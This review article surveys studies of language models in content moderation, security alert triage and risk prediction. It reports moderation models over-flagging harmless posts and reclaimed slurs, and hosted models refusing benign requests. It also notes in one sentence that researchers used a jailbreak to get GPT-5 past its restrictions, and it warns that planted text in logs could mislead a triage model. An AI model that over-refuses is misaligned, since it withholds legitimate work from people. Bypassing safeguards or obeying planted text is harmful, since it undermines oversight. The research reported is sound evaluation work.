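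Recent models still fill gaps in the rules differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two models that anyone can download. The models usually agreed, but Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude when Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. When the researchers asked which passages supported each answer, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions to it. The cited passages may not have produced the decisions, but both answers had some support in the policy.

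More detailed rules helped in the same study. Adding specific rules and exceptions to bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. Another option is to supply past decisions, as courts use precedents. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models, Jev and Laya, the five most similar earlier cases along with each post. Both models read ordinary text but return only fixed choices and scores. The cases generally improved Jev's decisions, but they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

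Habits from training can also lead models to misapply a rule. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small models to remove or allow 500 posts from a hate-speech collection without a policy. They then gave the models a policy that was either more permissive or more restrictive than the models' own tendencies. The policy changed only 48–73% of the decisions that the researchers counted as conflicting with it.

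The models failed to follow the policy in a smaller share of cases than the 27–52% that the figures imply. The researchers treated every initial removal by a model as conflicting with the permissive policy, and every initial decision to allow a post as conflicting with the restrictive one. But the permissive policy still banned explicit dehumanisation, and the restrictive one still allowed harmless posts, so some of the unchanged decisions were correct.

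A hosted model's behavior can also change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence, though it mainly measured models' own refusals, not their review of users' posts. The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, and the models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on passages about Israel rose substantially without any announcement. These rates do not measure wrongful removals, because refusing to repeat a passage is different from deciding whether a user may post it.

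### One slur under two readings

Some of the hardest gaps concern slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, meaning that its members use them among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. The written hate-speech policy for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, shows the difficulty. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), the policy prohibits content that targets people's identity or protected attributes, explicitly including racial slurs, but permits content that refers to a protected group in a positive way.

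Suppose a Black student posts a photograph of a friend's graduation and writes "So proud of you, my", followed by the n-word. If moderators apply the policy's ban on racial slurs based on the words alone, they must remove the post. There are decent reasons to read the policy this way. Moderators can apply it quickly and uniformly without knowing who is speaking, and abusers cannot avoid removal by claiming they were joking among friends.

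On a purpose-based reading, the policy exists to stop attacks on people for who they are. The caption praises someone and attacks nobody, so it stays up. This reading keeps the policy from silencing the people it is supposed to protect. The policy's wording supports both readings, so a model can interpret the caption correctly and adopt either one.

The purpose-based reading also depends on the poster's race, which the caption does not state. If a white classmate posted the same words, many readers would judge them differently. The platform could add a sentence allowing slurs that members of a group use about themselves, but it would then need to know who is a member, and few people would want it to guess a user's race from photographs. It would also have to decide what to do when one member of the group uses the word to insult another, which Chance and Chang note happens.

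The error count can depend heavily on how a rule is interpreted. Community members judged about 59% of the 300 posts in Chance and Chang's audit, or roughly 177, to be reclaimed uses of slurs. A system that removes all 300 makes no errors if the rule bans the slurs themselves, but produces roughly 177 false positives if the rule depends on why they are used.

### What the audits found

Chance and Chang's November 2026 audit tested how closely models follow the community's judgement. It used 100 English posts for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model), with the older Perspective classifier for comparison.

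They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If p is the share of posts on which two judges agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance:

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A model that labeled a random half of these posts as reclaimed would agree with the community 50% of the time, for a kappa of 0. Agreement on 60% of posts would give a kappa of 0.2, and perfect agreement would give 1. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the slur against women and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the best was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

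Whether a company had built a system specially for moderation made little difference. Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, but worsened those of Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The models repeated the wording of the definitions in their explanations whichever verdict they reached, so the definitions changed the explanations more than the verdicts.

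The low scores partly reflect the set-up. The dataset's annotators were instructed to assume that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt left this out, so the models had a harder question to answer. The longer prompt included it, and some of the improvement may have come from that assumption rather than from the definitions. WildGuard's result is weaker evidence of failure, because its makers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots and the audit counted any such flag as a verdict of "derogatory". The models date from around 2024, and 100 posts per slur are too few for precise comparisons. The set-up does not explain the gap between the n-word and the slur against women as easily, since the models lacked the same information about the author in both cases.

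An earlier comparison at the University of Pennsylvania used far more text, but the text was much less realistic. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes generated 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with a group's name and a hateful phrase, and some added a call for exclusion or harm. They ran the sentences through seven systems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective.

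The systems often gave different verdicts on identical sentences. They were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about class, education and personal interests, and their treatment of statements about Christians varied widely. A small part of the collection consisted of positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated these as harmful, which is consistent with judging sentences by the words in them, while the other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

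When the systems disagree, they cannot all be right, but the disagreement does not show which are wrong. Fasching and Lelkes had not yet compared the verdicts with human judgements, and real users seldom write sentences built from a template.

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined comments that human annotators had judged harmless in three public collections. They found that about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive words. GPT-4o was much more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive word, but few harmless comments did. In the largest collection, the researchers' sample had 1,381 harmless comments with offensive terms and 28,619 without. If a model wrongly flagged 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, it would make 276 errors in the first and 286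 in the second.

To find out what else leads the models to flag harmless comments, Wang and colleagues took up to 5,000 false positives from each of three models, all short comments without offensive words. They asked each model to describe who might have written the comment and in what situation, and measured which topics the model added. They then did the same for comments that the model had correctly passed. Debate, politics and conspiracy theories appeared more strongly in the descriptions for wrongly flagged comments. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes than the weaker models, but its mistakes were more concentrated in particular topics.

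The researchers stress that an imagined scene is not a record of why a model flagged a comment, so they ran a second test. They put topic cues in front of comments, which changed the false-positive rates. The topic analysis covers only GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which are all now old. If newer models behave the same way, a platform that upgrades its model could wrongly remove fewer posts overall, but political argument could make up a larger share of those removals.

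### Models compared with the systems they replace

Perspective, the older classifier, came near the bottom in Chance and Chang's audit, but none of these audits compared the models with the moderation that a social network actually runs. Majumdar and colleagues did so in September 2026, and their results favour the newer models. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images. Two of the researchers labelled each post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They then compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation, which uses automated classifiers for categories such as pornography and people for categories such as threats. The 1,000 posts they drew at random give the fairest comparison:

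| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. Gemini 3.5's F1 score was nearly three times that of Bluesky's deployed moderation system. Bluesky's system missed almost nine in ten of the posts that the researchers considered unsafe, while Gemini 3.5 missed a third.

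However, the researchers judged everything the deployed system flagged to be unsafe, while 45% of Gemini 3.5's flags were wrong. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a platform may care more about one of them. Gemini 3.5 is clearly better for choosing posts for a person to check, but worse for removing posts without a check. It found about 18 of the roughly 27 unsafe posts in the sample, and with so few posts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 81%.

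The researchers also tested 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labelled but that Bluesky had not labelled itself. They judged 35% of these unsafe, and the four models found 84–88% of the unsafe posts. The deployed system necessarily scored zero, because the researchers had picked only posts it had not flagged. No model wrongly flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as newsrooms and universities, though these were presumably easy cases. A version of LlamaGuard did much worse than the general model it was built on, with an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts compared with 0.44, and using the full policy did not close the gap.

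According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the Financial Times, Meta says that in tests since March 2026, its language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Meta has also reported that in early tests on posts offering or seeking sex, its AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

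These results are plausible, since human reviewers get tired and no person can hold 26,000 words of policy in mind for every post. But they are hard to interpret, because Meta gives relative improvements without the underlying error rates. Suppose human reviewers check 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly remove 200, for a total of 500 errors. If a model catches 10% more violations, it catches 770 and misses 230. If it also makes 13% fewer errors in total, it makes 435, so 205 of them must be wrongful removals, slightly more than before. Both of Meta's percentages could therefore be true without any benefit to users whose posts are harmless. Those users would benefit if the 13% refers to wrongful removals alone, but the published summary is unclear about which errors Meta counted.

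### Who sets the answers and who bears the errors

Every figure of this kind depends on a set of judgements that are treated as correct. For Bluesky, these came from three co-authors. Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers and trained the models partly on past human decisions in appeals, according to heise. A model trained on such decisions could well match the experts more often than an ordinary reviewer does. That is an achievement if the experts are right. But if they all judge slurs by the word alone, a model that removes every reclaimed use will be marked correct each time, and the test cannot reveal the problem.

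Average error rates also don't show which groups the errors affect. Suppose a platform has 9,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Amharic, and its human reviewers misjudge 10% of the posts in each language, or 1,000 in total. A model that misjudges 7.5% of the English posts and 19.5% of the Amharic ones makes 870 mistakes, which is 13% fewer, but the number of mistakes on Amharic posts rises from 100 to 195.

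Nobody outside Meta can tell whether something like this is happening, because there is little public evidence on languages other than English. The audits of reclaimed slurs, topics and hate speech all used English text. Meta says it covers the languages of 98% of people online, but this shows only that its systems accept those languages, not how well they handle them. Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance outside English among the reasons that platforms have been slow to rely on these models alone, though they expect this weakness to fade as models improve. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that its automated tools still handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English.

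Without language models, many languages may get very little moderation, because labelled examples for a classifier are expensive to collect in a language with few users. Aswad and colleagues count better moderation in such languages among the possible benefits of Meta's plans. They want Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones, which would do much to establish whether the models improve moderation in these languages.

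Human errors and model errors are also distributed differently. Suppose 100 slang expressions each appear in 1,000 harmless posts. If human reviewers wrongly remove 10% of these posts roughly at random, they make 10,000 mistakes, about 100 for each expression. A model that always classifies posts with 92 of the expressions correctly and always wrongly removes posts with the other eight makes only 8,000 mistakes. Its overall error rate is lower, but people who use those eight expressions have every post containing them removed. Reposting doesn't help them, whereas a different human moderator might have allowed the post.

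The evidence for this pattern is mostly indirect. Chance and Chang ran each query three times and got essentially identical explanations each time from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The brief bug that more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025 shows how far a single fault can spread, although Meta did not say what kind of system the bug affected.

Human reviewers' errors are not entirely random either, because reviewers share training and instructions. Meta reported that changes in reviewer training and workflow raised the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram, so many separate judgements must have shifted in the same direction. One advantage of a uniform error is that a company can correct it everywhere with one change, whereas no single instruction removes scattered human carelessness. But the company must first learn of the error, and small groups of users may find it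 hard to get its attention.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Some critics think better accuracy would not be enough, even if it reached every group. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that platforms limit what people can say without an electoral or constitutional mandate, so they need to give users another reason to accept their decisions. Being accurate, fast and open about the rules is enough in easy cases, where almost everyone agrees on the answer. In hard cases, there is no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy, so the platform has to earn acceptance by giving good reasons and letting the people affected take part.

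*Content Moderation by LLM* argues that researchers put too much effort into raising accuracy scores. It proposes that language models should instead separate hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, find context for human reviewers and help users participate. Neumann and colleagues are more pessimistic. They worry that volunteer moderators who hand decisions to a model will lose the knowledge they gain by making them, and that communities will rewrite their rules to suit the model. Because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, they would let it assist human moderators but not replace them.

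Most of what a large platform removes is spam and similar material, which is usually easy to judge. A shopkeeper who loses an account because a model mistook the shop for a scam mainly wants a correct decision, and a considerate explanation is a poor substitute. Human moderation has also had problems with legitimacy. Aswad and colleagues, who oversee Meta's decisions, write that a lack of transparency has long frustrated its users, and they call for independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating. A prompt might be an improvement, since a platform could publish it and let outsiders test it on thousands of posts, which nobody can do with a contractor's private judgement.

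This reply is convincing for spam, scams and impersonation, where people disagree about facts more than about values. It is much weaker for reclaimed slurs, because accuracy there is measured against an answer that somebody had to choose. A platform could match its own experts' decisions 99% of the time and still owe Black users an explanation of why those experts get to decide what the n-word means in those users' posts.

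But models also seem unlikely to supply good explanations. Chance and Chang's models used the same borrowed phrases to justify opposite verdicts. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT models to explain their false positives, the answers were vague and formulaic. One answer was that the comment "Can you read?" was toxic because its author probably meant to belittle someone's intelligence. A user who received that explanation would learn nothing about how the platform decides which comments are toxic.

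Sorting hard cases from easy ones may be a more promising use for a model, and this can at least be tested. A platform could ask several members of an affected community to label the same posts, then check whether the model sends the posts they disagree about to a human moderator. Chance and Chang go further and recommend keeping automated decisions out of any category in which meaning depends on who is speaking, and giving the affected communities a part in writing the policy.

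## Missing context in security triage

A model triaging security alerts can read an alert correctly, reason soundly from it and still reach the wrong verdict because it lacks one local fact, such as what a server is for or who approved a change. Somebody in the organisation usually knows that fact, whereas a gap in a moderation rule often means that nobody has decided the case yet. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* uses the term "benign triggers" for many such alerts. In these cases, a detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but only local context can show that the activity is legitimate in that organisation.

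### A nightly backup that looks like theft

Suppose a finance server sends 40 gigabytes of encrypted data to an outside address at 2 a.m., and detection software raises an alert for data theft. A thief might well copy data in bulk, at night and in encrypted form, but so would a backup program. The encryption hides the contents, so the traffic alone cannot settle the question. Other records in the company can:

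| Fact | Where the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| The server holds the accounts database, which needs a nightly backup | Asset inventory |
| The account that started the transfer exists only to run backups | Staff and account directory |
| The company rents the storage that receives the data | Supplier contracts and cloud settings |
| IT approved a move to this storage provider last week | Change records |
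| Analysts closed the same alert on earlier nights, and why | The SOC's case files |

None of these facts is enough on its own. An intruder who has taken over the backup account could send the data to their own storage at the same provider, so the model needs information on who owns the receiving storage. A local fact can also make a harmless-looking event alarming. If the company cancelled this backup a month ago, somebody should find out why the server is still sending data.

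Suppose 100 companies get the same alert, and the cause is a backup at 99 of them and data theft at the other. A model given only the alert can't distinguish the theft from the backups, so it can either close all 100 alerts and miss the theft, or escalate all 100 and raise 99 false alarms.

Missing context differs from hallucination, in which a model invents a fact. A model hallucinates if it closes an alert because "the change record approves this transfer" without having seen any such record. Missing context also differs from a lack of skill, as when the logs show that the destination changed last night but the model does not check them. One test is to give the model the missing fact and run the case again. If the verdict is now right, the model's reasoning was good enough, but reviewers still need to check whether the model could have looked up the fact with its tools.

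### Where investigations go wrong

To investigate an alert, the model reads it, forms a hypothesis, searches the logs, assesses what it finds, and closes or escalates the alert. Two studies show how models fail during this process.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, on 1,247 alerts recorded over four days, 225 of which came from an attack. The model started with only the alert and had to search for any other information. The researchers organised its work in five ways, from a single quick pass to repeated searches and self-review. The quick pass did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst approach missed 70.2%.

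*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 25 incidents from security training sites, with 229 questions such as which address had scanned the network. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident but got every question right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five.

Errors can begin with the alert. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models analyzing audit logs reported many harmless activities as possible attacks, though some identified data theft with few false alarms. In Jajodia and colleagues' tests of GPT-5, some of the material triggered policy-violation errors, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, to complete the work.

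When context is missing, a model may settle on an explanation too early. In one case from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the logs showed seven successful logins to one mail account within three minutes, all from the same internal address. The model proposed that this was an attack, with a stated confidence of 95%. The logins were harmless, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern.

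GPT-4.1 often treated an empty search result as a reason to close an alert, but a search for the wrong user or the wrong hour returns no records even if the logs contain the attack. In one approach, where each search built on the last, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five approaches, it closed an alert 1,148 times after finding no records, and 211 of those cases (18.4%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert that the model closed after empty searches was about as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random.

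An early failure can also make later steps fail. For example, a model that cannot extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic cannot answer any questions about the PDF. Such early failures were the most common cause of failure for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in Jajodia and colleagues' incidents, followed by incorrect commands. Hallucination was among the top three causes for only three of the weaker models.

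Asking GPT-4.1 to reconsider its verdict made the results worse. When the model reviewed its own decision, it corrected 16 errors but introduced 79. Having it write and answer checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132. In most of the reversals after self-review, the model reinterpreted evidence it already had without fetching new records.

Closing an alert ends the investigation, so it should require more evidence than escalating one. In four of the five approaches, however, the model had found records in fewer of its searches when it closed an alert than when it escalated one. Even when a model correctly escalates an alert, its summary for the next analyst can leave out information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working security operations center, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often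 omitted critical details or introduced factual errors.

Most of these failures came from poor searching rather than missing context in the strict sense. At least one of the five approaches caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the evidence was usually available. The test did not include change records or account roles, so it could not measure how well a model uses them.

Models do much better when they are given the evidence. Jajodia and colleagues also gave four models 100 alerts, each with a file of the relevant network traffic, and GPT-5 judged 98% of them correctly. It scored 97% on a second set of 35, though it missed one of the five real attacks. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 75% on the first set and 51% on the second. The two studies used different models and data, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that models find it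 harder to gather evidence than to judge it.

A model's performance also depends on which logs a company keeps, so a good score on one company's logs may not carry over to another's. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 370 cases from 56 reconstructed attacks and varied the logs available. With only the logs from individual computers, the overall share of the attackers' actions that the investigations covered fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions covered before no longer had enough cited evidence, even though that evidence was still available. What the investigations established therefore changed much more than the average did.

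### What helps

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* also tests a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents, each a model with its own role. One investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was sufficiently complete. On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five simpler approaches, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

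The improvement may come more from better handling of evidence than from dividing the work among several agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full team, a difference that could be due to chance. It also processed less than a fifth as much text. This agent already treated an empty search as inconclusive, and its tools distinguished a search that found nothing from one that had failed.

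AIDA's precision would be much lower at a more realistic base rate. If only one alert in 1,000 were real and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its escalations would be real.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from dividing the work among specialised agents, in tests on alerts from real companies. On alerts that needed action, a single model had an F1 score of 0.61 without tools and 0.66 with tools to look up logs, user records and asset records. The team of specialised agents scored 0.78. The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% for the single model with tools to 14.2% for the team, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security vendor. Because the tools combined company records with logs, the study does not show how much the records alone helped.

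*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on local knowledge, using alerts and analysts' decisions from a large company's security operations center. In its system, a model writes triage rules from 100 past decisions and revises them after errors. The system accepts a set of rules only if they catch every real threat among those 100 alerts. One alert type concerned programs that access stored Windows passwords, which both attackers and legitimate security software do. Without rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 escalated almost all of these alerts and classified only 22% correctly. With the rules, its accuracy rose to 91% and it missed no threats.

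However, those scores are for the same alerts that the system used to write the rules. On 150 later alerts, accuracy with the rules was only 54%, about the same as without them. The rules still made the model safer, since it caught all 19 threats with them and about 83% without them. Accuracy fell because about 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared before, such as new security software and new employees' applications. The model correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47% of those from unfamiliar ones. For the other three alert types, the rules improved accuracy on later alerts by 6 to 14 percentage points.

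Local knowledge can also lead a model to dismiss real threats. While the system was developing its rules for password alerts, one version that excused trusted software raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but missed two of the eight threats. Similarly, a rule to ignore nightly transfers to the backup provider could hide a real theft. An intruder who can write to the company's logs or records may also be able to mislead the model by planting text there.

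Some of the missing facts are not in any record. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and built assistants with its analysts. They started with the written playbooks and a vendor's example searches, then added examples from their own fieldwork and finally real cases from the analysts. The analysts were sceptical at first but came to use the assistants regularly, which is evidence that they found them useful but not that the assistants were accurate. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also said that language models are weak on organisation-specific knowledge, but they blamed this more on their own SOCs' poor preparation than on the models.

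### How analysts use the models

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), the ten-month study of analysts' GPT-4 queries mentioned earlier, suggests that analysts often supply the local context themselves. It found that analysts used the model to make sense of what they were seeing and to build context, not to make high-stakes decisions. According to the *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the analysts preferred to receive evidence and context for their own decisions.

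It is sensible for analysts to ask the model for general knowledge and supply the local knowledge themselves. An analyst who does not recognise a command can ask the model what it does, then use local knowledge to recognise it as part of the nightly backup. But a record of analysts' queries does not show whether the answers were right. Analysts might also delegate more to a newer system that can search the company's records by itself.

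### Microsoft's trials

The strongest experimental evidence on whether these tools help analysts comes from Microsoft, which sells one. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the company's agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. He randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. One worked without the agent, one saw its verdicts and reasons, and one received emails in an order set by the agent without knowing that AI was involved. Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set of 93 reported by Microsoft employees.

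The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors by swapping some of its verdicts and explanations. He then calculated how a team would perform if, as in the real product, the agent closed every email it judged harmless and analysts saw only the rest. With an error-free agent, the team's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93, and analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's measurements, the team's F1 rose to 0.77. The team's recall fell from 79% to 70%, though this difference could be due to chance.

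Most of the time saved came from not reading emails the agent had judged harmless, which is also the main risk. When Bono planted a wrong "not malicious" verdict, analysts who saw it missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the agent. He argues that showing analysts the emails judged harmless has little benefit, because they mostly agree with the agent. But analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the malicious emails, and a product that automatically closes every email the agent judges harmless would miss them all.

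The trial may also overstate the benefit for a company's own staff. The analysts came from outside Microsoft, so they probably did not know which suppliers and internal services normally email its employees. Those working without the agent wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails. Bono does not test whether missing context caused this, but in-house analysts might make fewer such mistakes and so gain less from the agent.

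Microsoft (2026) has since cited "independent" randomised studies in which analysts' verdicts were 77% more accurate when they used the agent. That figure matches the best case from Bono, a Microsoft employee.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Microsoft trial of its general security assistant, in which participants summarised an incident, analysed a script and did two other tasks in an environment built for the experiment. Newcomers to the profession were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with the assistant, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Experienced analysts were 7% more accurate and 22% faster, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. One would expect experienced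 analysts to gain less from a tool that mainly supplies general skill, which they already have. Because the environment was artificial, the trial cannot show whether the assistant also makes up for missing knowledge of a real company.

### Whether a stronger model is enough

Stronger models should avoid many of the search errors. In Jajodia and colleagues' incidents, GPT-4o answered an average of 58% of the questions and gave up on about a quarter, while GPT-5 answered 81% and almost never gave up. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so these scores and those of GPT-4.1 are a poor guide to what the best current models would miss.

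A stronger model cannot deduce a fact that is missing from everything it can read. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second model, Kimi-K2.6, so the effect of changing the model can be compared with the effect of adding local rules. The table gives accuracy on the same alerts that were used to write the rules, so the scores with rules overstate how well the rules would work on new alerts.

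| Alert type | DeepSeek, no rules | Kimi, no rules | DeepSeek, with rules | Kimi, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 55% | 73% | 78% | 96% |
| Suspicious programs | 66% | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| Access to stored passwords | 22% | 22% | 91% | 98% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 92% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

Changing the model helped considerably with phishing, where most of the evidence is in the email itself. Judging the password alerts depends on knowing which programs the company trusts. Changing the model made no difference to those alerts, but local rules made a very large difference. Missing context would produce these results, but two models are too few to confirm that it was the cause, and both may simply have been too cautious about passwords.

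*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that three of the 225 attack alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three, which were nearly half of its seven misses.

A stronger model could instead become better at detecting when it lacks information it needs. In the backup example, it could report that the verdict depends on who owns the receiving storage and search the supplier contracts for the owner. If the company has not given it access to the contracts, it could send the question to the IT team. This would be much better than a confident wrong verdict, but it only works if the owner is on record or somebody is available to answer at two in the morning.

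## Wrong targets, miscalibration and instability in risk prediction

A model can have all the relevant facts and still produce a misleading risk score. Suppose a prison service gives a prisoner a 30% risk of reoffending. The number may actually be his chance of being arrested again, not of reoffending (a wrong target). It may be too low, because 45 of every 100 prisoners with that score go on to reoffend (miscalibration). Or it may jump to 50% when somebody adds an irrelevant detail to his file, such as that he likes chocolate (instability). These faults need different remedies, and a score free of one can still be badly affected by another.

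### Predicting what the records contain

Developers can train and test a model only on recorded outcomes. These often do not include the outcome they care about, so they use a substitute, or proxy. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. Its scores appeared to match costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Checking the predictions against costs could not have revealed this, because cost was itself a flawed measure of need.

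In criminal justice, re-arrest is a similarly flawed measure of reoffending. Suppose two districts each release 100 prisoners, and 30 in each district reoffend. Police arrest 24 of the reoffenders in the heavily policed district and 12 in the other. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will put the average risk at 24% in one district and 12% in the other, although people reoffend equally often in both. If the higher scores also lead to closer supervision, that supervision may produce more arrests, which then appear to confirm the scores.

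Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, name two risk assessment tools that rely on re-arrest, COMPAS in the United States and OASys in England and Wales. Better records take a lot of work, because even a return to prison does not prove that someone reoffended. Courts are slow, and the new sentence may be for a crime committed before the first sentence. For prisons in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition of reoffending into rules for searching court and prison records. They revised the rules until the results matched government researchers' labels, then applied them to more than 17,500 releases. Their method excludes arrests that never led to a prison sentence, but it still cannot count undetected crimes.

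A target can also be wrong when the record is accurate, because past decisions changed the outcome. Suppose a child-protection hotline receives 1,000 reports of severe neglect and investigates 900 of them. Without help, 60% of these children would be reported again within six months, but investigation and services cut this to 10%. That makes 90 repeat reports among the investigated children and 60 among the other 100, or 15% overall. The hotline also receives 1,000 milder reports and investigates none, and 20% of those children are reported again. A model trained on all the records will rate the severe cases as safer than the mild ones. If staff follow it, they will stop investigating the children whom investigation helped most.

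Hotline staff need to know what would happen to a child without intervention. In Zhang and Coston's notation, X is the information the hotline has about the child, Y is the recorded outcome and Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. The model should estimate the expected value of Y(0) given X, but if trained on all the records it estimates the expected value of Y given X. One remedy is to train only on the children whom the hotline did not investigate, which gives an estimate of 60% for the severe cases. This works only if those 100 children resemble the other 900 in every relevant respect that is missing from the records. If staff chose not to investigate them because the calls about them sounded less worrying, 60% is too low.

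### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for such predictors, so the model may end up choosing the target. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training, and tested whether the code accounted for the effect of past decisions. They varied how much guidance they gave and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of the grades by hand. The table shows how often the code estimated the outcome that would occur without intervention.

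| Guidance in the prompt | Models tested in | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | September 2026 | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How interventions affect outcomes | August 2026 | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How interventions affect outcomes | September 2026 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | August 2026 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
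| Target, assumption and method | September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could solve the problem, and nearly all of them did when given a plain description of the setting. Without that description, their responses often identified the problem but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of their child-welfare responses, most of which also included a warning that the code predicted outcomes under past practice. An analyst who runs the code without reading the explanation will not learn of the problem.

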